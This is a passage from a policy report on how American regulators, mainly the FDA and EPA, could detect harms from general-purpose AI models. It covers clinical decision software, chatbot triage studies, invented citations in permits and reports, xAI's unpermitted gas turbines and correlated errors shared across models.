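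The FDA has also stopped enforcing its requirements for some software that fails the third condition because it gives a professional a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble qualifies, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does not. The boundary is vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "time-critical", and the official at the town hall said that some 24-hour predictions might pass.

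A second document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers wellness products such as apps that coach people on sleep or stress. The agency says it will not examine low-risk products of this kind, even to find out whether they are devices, or enforce adverse-event reporting for them. This policy does not apply to a product that refers to specific diseases, gives guidance on treatment or prompts a particular clinical action.

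| What the model does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Asks an insurer to approve a treatment | Probably not a device |
| Lists arthritis treatments for a doctor, with the guidelines behind them | Not a device |
| Recommends to a doctor the one suitable antibiotic | The FDA does not enforce its requirements |
| Warns a nurse that a patient may have sepsis | A device, which the FDA oversees |
| Tells a patient whether chest pain can wait | A device, if the company intends that use |
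| Coaches a user on sleep | A wellness product, which the FDA does not examine |

One chatbot can fall under every row of this table in an afternoon. In 2024 the FDA gave the hypothetical example of an app meant only to list known interactions between herbs and drugs. A generative version might go on to suggest a different combination, which would give the product a device function that the company never intended.

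There is a legal argument for the FDA's restraint. Critics of its 2022 guidance, including the present chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance imposed conditions not in the statute. The agency cannot review products that Congress has excluded from its authority. But it chose to leave the single-recommendation tools and low-risk wellness devices alone, and could reverse that choice.

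### What it takes to see a clinical harm

An investigator first needs a reference standard, meaning a trusted answer to compare with the software's. The cheapest is a panel of doctors who agree on what a written case requires. A better one comes from specialists who examine real patients. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) used this kind of standard to compare two chatbots with emergency nurses. The patient's later outcome is usually better still, but it takes longer to learn and may be in another hospital's records.

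Overall accuracy can be badly misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose the hospital group receives 10,000 messages in a month, and the model has to flag as urgent the 100 from people who need emergency care.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 40 | 150 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,750 | 9,810 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 9,790 of the 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97.9%, but it misses 60 of the 100 emergencies. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model catches, is the measure that matters most to patients, and here it is 40%.

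If the hospital adjusts the model to flag more readily, it catches 90 emergencies but also raises 1,000 false alarms. Accuracy falls to 89.9%, and nurses must read 1,090 flagged messages instead of 190. Whether catching 50 more emergencies is worth the nurses' extra time is a clinical judgement, and someone who looked only at accuracy would pick the wrong version.

Missed emergencies are also hard to find. A nurse who reads all 190 flagged messages will find the false alarms but none of the missed emergencies, which are among the other 9,810. A random check of 200 messages would contain about two emergencies. The hospital would do better to start with patients who arrived at an emergency department and look up what the model had told them a day or two earlier.

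Harm is harder to detect in subgroups. Suppose eight of the 100 emergencies are in Spanish and the model catches one of them. Even if it were equally good in both languages, it would do that badly by chance about one month in ten. After a year at the same rates, it would have caught 12 of 96, and the difference would be clear. By then the developer may have replaced the model more than once, so the evidence would be about a model the hospital no longer uses. Follow-up after release therefore needs a record of which version gave which answer.

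### Two older faults and who found them

American health systems use software to pick out patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. One widely used product, sold by Optum, ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, together with their diagnoses, test results and bills.

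Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Above the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had 26% more chronic conditions. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so cost was a poor measure of need. Selecting patients by health would have raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

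The product would have passed a test of how well it predicted patients' bills. The researchers found the fault because they had a measure of illness that did not come from the bills. Optum then confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that removed 84% of the excess illness. The FDA was not involved, and software that allocates places in a care programme may well fall outside the definition of a medical device.

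The second case involved sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis warning model that Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, included in its software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

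Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At Michigan it scored 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model did some good by catching 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, but it raised a great many alarms.

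Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, and in 2022 it reworked the product and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Hospital researchers found this fault too, and they needed the full record of each stay, including the hour treatment began. When Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did no better than chance, because it had largely been detecting that the doctors were already worried.

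The FDA had not reviewed Epic's model. The agency's current guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices, so it could now demand evidence for a similar product.

### Chatbots and triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions and gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each, changing details such as the patient's race. Three doctors set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines. Most of the team worked at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and they needed neither patient records nor help from OpenAI.

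In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52%, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 answers concern only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so newspapers would be wrong to report that the chatbot "misses half of emergencies". It made no such error in another 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke. Across both sets, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%, so it depends heavily on which emergencies the doctors choose to write about.

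The individual failures are more informative than the rate. In the asthma case, the chatbot identified a warning sign in the blood results and then explained it away. When a patient described thoughts of taking pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger. The test was too small to show whether race affected under-triage, as the data were consistent with anything from about 8 points less for Black patients to 14 points more.

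Other tests give a similar range. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a blinded benchmark, found under-triage rates of 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Google's Gemini and 22% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The ranking is rough because it rests on 90 answers from each chatbot, but a regulator who treated chatbots as a single category would miss a twofold difference between the lowest and highest rates.

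Written cases also leave out the person using the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to resolve. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. Participants left out symptoms or misread the answers. The researchers could see this only by watching people use the chatbots, which tests of a model alone don't include.

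Evidence from actual care is more reassuring. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17%, and none of its studies reported a serious injury attributable to the software. But the studies were small. One of the larger samples had 877 patients, and even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as one in 300, or thousands of people in a service with millions of users.

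A chatbot can also reduce errors. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, studied almost 40,000 visits in which some clinicians had an assistant built on one of OpenAI's general-purpose models (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Independent doctors who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the assistant. The developer and the deployer measured this together, and they needed both the model's output and the clinics' notes.

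### What reports reach the FDA

After a device goes on sale, the FDA relies mainly on adverse-event reports for information about it. A manufacturer must tell the agency, normally within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may also report, but are not required to.

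Reporting works best when a device visibly breaks. The woman's heart attack would be reported only if somebody connected it with the message, and neither she nor the second hospital has much reason to. The FDA also cannot calculate an error rate from reports, because they do not show how many people used the device safely. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe. For medicines, the FDA can also search insurers' records through a network called Sentinel and count heart attacks among everyone who took a drug. It cannot do the same for people who received a chatbot's advice, because the advice generates no insurance claim.

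The FDA's device reporting rules do not apply to software that is not a medical device. If a public chatbot is not sold for a medical purpose, a company such as OpenAI or Google may hold thousands of conversations that ended badly without these rules requiring it to report any of them to the FDA.

### The FDA's side

The agency does stop faulty products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls involving 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by late 2024. It can also refuse a product before anyone uses it, and it reads confidential test results that academics never see. It had reviewed neither product in the older cases, so they do not show how well it finds faults in devices it reviews.

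The FDA has barely begun to review patient-facing language models. In July 2026 it cleared UpDoc, the first device software in which a language model talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The clearance is narrow because a fixed algorithm works out the drug dose and the language model only handles the conversation, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. Steptoe adds that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices but none for mental health, although more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

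Makary defended leaving chatbots alone by arguing that the FDA should guard against major safety concerns but not shut down a useful product over one inaccurate result. That is sensible, and people without a doctor may be better off with a fallible chatbot than with nothing. But the agency needs a way to learn that a concern is major, and for products it does not treat as devices, it depends on people like the Mount Sinai doctors to tell it.

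The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August. It is considering competence tests loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper leaves open which functions are devices, and the FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*).

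Groups representing hospitals and doctors told the FDA that developers should be accountable for these tools because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups are probably right about the model itself, but the record suggests that developers are not the best judges of its effects on patients. Epic's own figures were too favourable, and Optum had not noticed what its scores did to Black patients. Few hospitals, however, have researchers like Michigan's. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of the American hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and only 44% had checked them for bias.

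So the FDA has the standard and the power to demand evidence, while hospitals have the records in which harm shows up. A central AI body that took over the FDA's role would still need those records, and clinicians to interpret them. The discussion paper offers one way to involve model developers, who could file information about their models with the FDA for makers of medical products to refer to in their own applications. Filing would be voluntary, and if a chatbot reached patients directly rather than through a medical product, there would be no application for its developer's file to support.

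## Recognising harm to the environment

Environmental harm can affect people who have never used an AI model, such as those living downstream of a mine or downwind of a power plant, and it can take years to appear. A general-purpose model can contribute to this harm through mistakes in the permit documents it helps write, mistakes in assessing chemicals or reading pollution monitors, and the power and water its data centres use. Different laws apply to each, and most of them involve the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

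| Source of harm | Main laws | Responsible bodies | Whom they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in permits and impact statements | National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), Clean Water Act | The federal agency deciding on the project; for discharges into water, the EPA or a state | The permit applicant, and only rarely its consultancy; not the developer |
| Errors in chemical assessment or monitoring | Toxic Substances Control Act, Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act | EPA and the states | The chemical manufacturer or plant operator, which may be the deployer; not the developer |
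| Power, water and emissions of data centres | Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act, state water law | State and local agencies, under EPA supervision | The owner of the plant, which is occasionally the developer |

### One permit, two mistakes

Under NEPA, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before approving a project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must consider the harm but may still approve the project. In practice, the applicant often supplies the text. Acharya, Lakha and colleagues note in *DraftNEPABench* that many agencies are setting up procedures to review documents that project sponsors have prepared. In the running example, the mining company's consultancy may therefore draft the government's assessment of the mine. The Clean Water Act is stricter, because the mine may discharge into a stream only under a permit that limits the discharge.

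Suppose the consultancy's model makes two mistakes. It cites a study of trout that does not exist, and it gives the mine's discharge as 10 litres a second when the engineering report gives 10 as the average and 30 as the peak. The stream carries 90 litres a second with 2 micrograms of copper per litre, the mine's water contains 50, and the limit for the stream is 9. An analyst works out the concentration after mixing by adding up the copper and dividing by the total flow:

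- At 10 litres a second: (90 × 2 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 6.8 micrograms per litre.
- At 30 litres a second: (90 × 2 + 30 × 50) / 120 = 14 micrograms per litre.

The draft describes a mine that stays within the limit, but the real mine would exceed it by more than half whenever it discharged at its peak.

| Stage | Who looks | The invented study | The understated discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The consultancy's staff | They find it by looking up the reference | They find it by comparing the draft with the engineering report |
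| Agency review | The permitting agency, and the EPA, which comments on other agencies' impact statements | They find it if they check references | A hydrologist would probably ask about peak flow |
| Public comment | Residents, campaign groups, other agencies | Anyone with a search engine can find it | Someone must know the stream or read the technical appendix |
| Lawsuit | A judge | It matters if the decision rested on it | A judge will usually ignore it if nobody raised it earlier |
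| Operation | The mine, which samples its own discharge, and inspectors | Nobody has a reason to look | Samples reveal it, after the copper has reached the stream |

Anyone can find out from a desk that a study was invented. The understated discharge is harder to spot because it is a real figure from a real report, and only someone who knows how mines behave in wet weather is likely to question it. Local knowledge matters too. One resident wrote that the stream shrinks to half its usual size in August. At 45 litres a second, even the understated discharge would raise the copper to 10.7 micrograms. She wrote in Spanish, and the model left her objection out of its summary of the comments. If the agency sorts comments with a tool built on the same model, that tool may miss it too.

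Courts are unlikely to catch either mistake. Judges ask whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or capricious, as the Congressional Research Service explains, which is a much lower bar than whether it was right. In *Seven County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway for crude oil in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the contents of an impact statement. Zeeh (2026) suspects that the aim was "declawing environmental review". NAEP, the association for professionals who write and review these documents, counted 14 appeals over full impact statements in 2025. The agencies won 12 outright and the other two in part. Those results may partly reflect good documents, but they give agencies little reason to worry that a court will reject an inadequate statement.

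An applicant commits a crime by knowingly lying in a water permit application, but not by trusting its consultancy's software. The agency can send the draft back, but it has no power to ask the developer why the model used the average flow or whether the model has done the same in other drafts.

### Invented sources in official documents

The best-documented cases of invented citations are in health reports. In May 2025 the Trump administration published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which blamed environmental toxins, among other causes, for a decline in life expectancy, according to the Daily Herald. The news outlet NOTUS found at least seven faulty citations, some to papers that did not exist and others that misdescribed real ones (Tuquero, 2025). The Washington Post then checked all 522 footnotes and found at least 37 citations that appeared more than once,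 and some of the links contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools (summarised by iAfrica). The administration replaced the invented sources and in some places had to revise the findings they had supported.

In November 2025 The Independent reported that a 526-page health report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained invented citations. Deloitte corrected and reissued the report. iAfrica adds that Canadian contract terms have since required bidders to disclose any intended use of AI.

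Both reports were prominent enough that journalists read them closely and caught the problems after publication. A permit for one mine rarely gets that attention. In *Beyond the hype*, a talk to environmental professionals in May, Schramm (2026) warned that agencies were already receiving AI-written reports with fabricated citations, wrong regulatory references and text that could describe any site. The slides neither name nor count these documents, so they don't show how common the problem is. The warning is plausible, though, because consultancies have the same tools as Deloitte and less money for checking.

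### How agencies use and test the models

Federal agencies are themselves adopting AI for environmental review. The Interior Department has ordered wider use of it, with a "human in the loop", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*. The Energy Department funds PermitAI, a programme at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes its tools, which include CommentNEPA and SearchNEPA. SearchNEPA lets reviewers search more than 140,000 past documents by asking questions in plain language. Faster search could, for instance, help the mine's reviewer find earlier mines whose discharges exceeded the forecast.

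Acharya and colleagues, most of them at PNNL, ran the most relevant test of drafting. Nineteen experts turned sections of published impact statements into 102 writing tasks, each with instructions, reference documents and a marking scheme. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which can open files and revise their own drafts, wrote the sections. Language models marked the drafts from 1 to 5 on structure, clarity, accuracy and references, and the researchers compared these marks with experts' marks. The agents did better than ordinary models that received only retrieved passages. The researchers called the results promising but saw "room for improvement".

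In the mine's case, the test shows little about whether an agent would notice a missing survey, because the experts supplied the right references. The marking also used the published text as the model answer and nobody went to the sites, so an agent that reproduced an old error would lose no marks. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since one of its employees was an author, its agent was one of the three, and faster reviews would help companies that need new data centres.

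*Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier PNNL benchmark, tested models that developers have since replaced on 1,590 questions about nine environmental impact statements. The models did best when given the exact passage containing the answer and struggled with whole documents. Newer models read long documents much better, but a reviewer still needs to know which passages an impact statement should contain.

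### Chemicals and monitors

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical, and the agency normally has 90 days to judge the risk. The company must submit any test results it has but need not run a standard set of tests first. The EPA often has to estimate toxicity from similar chemicals.

A language model can help by reading the studies, but a small misreading can reverse the result. Suppose a study found harm in rats at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day but none at 5, and workers would take in about 0.1. A toxicologist divides the harmless dose by the exposure and gets a margin of 50. The usual target is at least 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, so the EPA would probably restrict the chemical or ask for more tests. If the model reports 50 as the harmless dose, the margin becomes 500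 and the chemical appears safe.

An experienced toxicologist would probably catch this mistake, but the EPA may no longer have enough of them, having announced in 2025 that it would close its research office. Without them, the mistake could go unnoticed for decades. American companies began making the long-lasting compounds known as PFAS in the 1940s, and the EPA set its first enforceable limits on them in drinking water only in 2024.

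The EPA can order the manufacturer to test the chemical or stop selling it, including when the manufacturer used the model for its own assessment. The Act gives the agency no comparable power over the model's developer.

Many factories monitor their own pollution and report the results to a state agency or the EPA. If a model misreads a sensor log and hides a month of illegal discharges, the operator is still liable, because civil liability under the Clean Water Act does not require intent. This makes enforcement easier than under the credit regulators' new standard, which may not treat an unintended harm as a violation. But environmental regulators still need someone to take a sample to detect the discharges.

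Enforcement staff may also use models to assemble a case. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in China with 2,521 items built from real enforcement cases, standards and practitioners' reviews. Medium-sized models came close to the best ones on structured tasks, but larger models did not reliably overcome weak reasoning from evidence. Staff need that reasoning to trace pollution in a river sample to the factory that caused it.

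### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Data centres are the only case in which environmental law has reached an AI developer. In June 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its chatbot Grok, and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and aggravate asthma. The Clean Air Act requires large sources of pollution to get a permit before construction, usually from a state or local agency.

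Residents noticed the turbines first. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit that represents groups opposing the plant, asked the county health department for the permits in August 2024 and learned that there were none. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines in April 2025. The mayor said only 15 were running, so SELC commissioned thermal images, which show hot exhaust, and found more than 30 running. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) threatened to sue, and in July the county gave it a permit for 15.

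By then xAI had a second data centre under way, and it put 27 turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Neighbours complained of noise in November 2025. In January 2026 reporters flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 turbines running without permits (Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*). One resident with asthma had already emptied the house across the street, which the family had owned for generations.

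Both local regulators knew about the turbines but considered them exempt. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that they were mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than 12 months. Lorries are mobile sources too, but their engines have to meet federal standards. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that the EPA has not written such standards for portable turbines. The agency therefore warned in January that exempting them "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". But when Floodlight asked about enforcement, the EPA referred it to state and local authorities, and Mississippi answered that the EPA's rule had changed nothing.

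The NAACP sued xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi in April 2026, under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens take polluters to court. The Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, with the EPA administrator's backing (Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss it (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She held that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court, and that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted. The court has yet to decide penalties, which could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. In November Mississippi's permit board upheld a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site, now owned by SpaceX,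 which has absorbed xAI (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

A thermal camera and a records request were enough to detect the harm. Neither required any knowledge of AI, so a central AI body with excellent engineers would have added nothing to the detection. The environmental agencies had the legal standard and the power to enforce it, but chose not to. Citizens could act without any agency's agreement because Congress had given them their own right to sue.

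### What the turbines did to the air

It is much harder to establish how far the turbines worsened the air. Investigators first estimate what the turbines emit, then use a dispersion model to calculate how the pollution spreads, based on wind, weather and chimney height. They can check the result against measurements from monitors on the ground, but the neighbourhoods nearest the first Memphis site had no permanent monitors.

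*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, by Batbaatar and colleagues, examines the data centre's effect on two Memphis neighbourhoods. Their dispersion model predicted a rise of about 1% in fine particles, which were already above the national limit. Other main pollutants stayed well below their limits. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles, and two days of monitoring in June 2025 matched the model for most of the pollutants measured. The laboratory's methods could not detect low levels of benzene and several other chemicals.

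For TIME, researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data on nitrogen dioxide, which turbines are better known for emitting than dust. Average nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after June 2024, and peaks close to the site rose by 79%. The two analyses are compatible, because a plant can barely alter the average amount of dust and still cause hours of high nitrogen dioxide nearby. Neither is conclusive. The satellite comparison cannot rule out other causes of the change, such as weather. The dispersion model relied on the company's reported emissions and on information about how many turbines were running, and the team published its first results a month before the thermal images appeared.

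The Southaven figures are mostly forecasts. NAACP (2026) put the 27 turbines' potential emissions at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably the most of any industrial site in the Memphis area. Potential emissions assume the turbines run as much as the law or their design allows, and only 15 were running when the drone flew over. A study SELC released in February estimated that the 41 permanent turbines would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year (SELC's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026)). Because more than a million people live in the area, the total could be that large even if pollution rose very little for each person, but nobody could identify the individuals the plant made ill.

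Future investigators may have less evidence because the EPA's January rule dropped annual performance tests and much of the reporting for a new category of turbines, those that stay at a site no longer than 24 months (EPA, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines*, 2026). The owner must instead keep proof that the manufacturer certified the turbine and, for older units, that it has been tested in the past five years.

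### Whether AI needs its own environmental duty

In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, environmental harm appears in seven provisions, from Taiwan, India, Kenya, the United Kingdom and Brazil, all of them entries in general lists of AI risks. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction that had legislated an environmental duty specific to AI, but they caution against treating the gap as a finding. Ordinary environmental law still applies in all of these places, and the mapping left out rules on the energy used to train models, strain on electricity grids and the use of AI in impact assessment. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, though this duty does not require them to limit it.

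The case for a separate duty on emissions is weak. A turbine pollutes the same amount whether it powers a chatbot or an aluminium smelter, and Judge Brown needed only the existing rules to decide that xAI's plant was not exempt. A second set of limits from an AI regulator would give the owner a chance to exploit disagreements between the two agencies. Disagreement between the EPA and Mississippi had already delayed enforcement.

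However, existing law regulates one site at a time. If the developer in the running example rents computers from a cloud company that buys electricity from a utility, the utility holds the air permit, and neither the developer nor its four customers need one. The Clean Water Act covers what a data centre discharges, but states mostly regulate how much water it takes. NEPA usually applies only if the project needs federal approval, money or land. So an environmental agency can know exactly what one power plant emits but be unable to find out how much pollution a particular model causes. Only the developer and its suppliers could work out that figure, which is a good reason to require them to disclose it.

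The simplest remedy for mistakes in documents is for an agency to require applicants to say where they used a model and to certify that a named person had checked every source and discharge figure. This would resemble the Canadian contract terms and would need no AI regulator. Checking every number would slow the work that people bought the model to speed up, and an honest certificate can still be wrong. But the person who signs would have a reason to open the engineering report and find the figure of 30 litres a second.

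## What only a central body can see

When the developer's March update makes the model worse at Spanish, the bank supervisor, the housing department and the FDA may each find a few mistakes, and each will probably blame the firm it is examining. Supporters of a central AI body argue that sector regulators miss faults that several fields share and lack access to what developers know. They also argue that too few people can test these models to staff every agency, and that some dangers fall under no sector's law.

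### One fault in many places

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three landlords, and each landlord rejects 20% of them. If the landlords decide independently, all three will reject about 8 people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%). If all three use one model that decides identically, they will all reject the same 200 people.

| Landlords who reject the applicant | Independent decisions | One shared model |
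|---|---|---|
| None | 512 people | 800 people |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |

The landlords send 600 rejections in both cases, and each landlord's records show 200. An inspector who examined the landlords one at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

The comparison exaggerates the effect, because landlords have always rejected some of the same people for the same good reasons. Suppose 100 of the applicants cannot afford any of the flats, and each landlord also rejects 100 of the other 900 for its own reasons. About 101 people get no flat without the model, compared with 200 with it. The number doubles, far less than the 25-fold increase in the table, but nearly all of the extra 99 would otherwise have found a landlord willing to take them.

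*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who pick in turn from the same candidates. If both follow one algorithm's ranking, the second to pick gets its second choice. An employer who ranks the candidates independently may spot someone the algorithm undervalued. Both employers may still prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate than their own judgement, yet they can end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used it.

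*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures shared failure by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For the landlords in the table, this gives 20 / 0.8, or 25. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the measure. Building them on the same general model had mixed effects, depending on how each system adapted it. Real deployers do adapt their models, so three screening firms with different instructions and cut-offs would score well below 25.

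Pooling cases also makes a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose each of the four regulators in the running example reviews 50 Spanish-language cases a month, and the model normally gets 4% of them wrong. The update raises the rate to 8%, so each regulator sees four errors instead of two. Chance alone would produce four or more errors about one month in seven, so a busy official would reasonably ignore them. Together the regulators see 16 errors where they would expect eight. Chance alone would produce that many or more less than one month in 100.

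This is a good argument for combining reports, but combining them does not require a body that can overrule anyone. It also depends on the sector regulators' own work. The lender's file might record "income not verified" and the hospital's "inappropriate advice", and neither mentions Spanish. Someone who understands each file has to trace the mistake to the language before anyone can count the cases together.

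### Different models, similar mistakes

If the landlords bought models from different developers, their decisions would vary more, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between individually accurate models, which suggests that models converge on the same errors as they improve.

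Later measurements support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was about the same on the 414 questions without signs of this.

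*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A lender who asked several models for a second opinion could therefore get the same mistake several times.

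These figures come from exam questions and forecasts, so they may be quite different for rental references or loan files. But they support having somebody compare models across developers, since a regulator who saw one developer's model fail might not learn that its rivals' models fail too. The researchers could spot the shared mistakes on Colombian law only because they had the correct answers. In lending or medicine, the people who can supply those answers mostly work in the field.

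### What the developer knows

The developer knows when it changed the model, what data it added and what its own tests showed beforehand, and it hears complaints from all its customers. A lender's or a hospital's files contain none of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions this year's security incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened before any sector regulator would have had a reason to look.

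A legislature can give any agency the legal power to get this kind of access, as Congress did when it let bank regulators examine banks' suppliers. There is still a practical case for a single point of access. Without it, a developer with customers in 30 regulated fields would have to answer 30 sets of questions, and 30 agencies would hold copies of test results that could help an attacker.

However, the two best-known central evaluators have no general power to demand this information. The American one, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has relied on companies agreeing to share details of their models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and the AI Safety Institute before that. The White House task force above it has no statutory authority either, as Stan reports in *Trump names four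 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department, and the Prime Minister has asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

A developer that cooperates voluntarily can decide what to show. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel describes "information capture", in which a company gives its regulator only selected evidence, which the regulator cannot check. A central body without legal powers is as exposed to this as a housing department.

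### Too few people who can test a model

Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. According to von Knebel, regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private firms pay more, and regulators short of staff and money come to depend on the firms they oversee. If a government hired 60 good evaluators and spread them over 30 agencies, each agency would have two and would lose half of its evaluation capacity if one resigned.

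The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026, an Associated Press story). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

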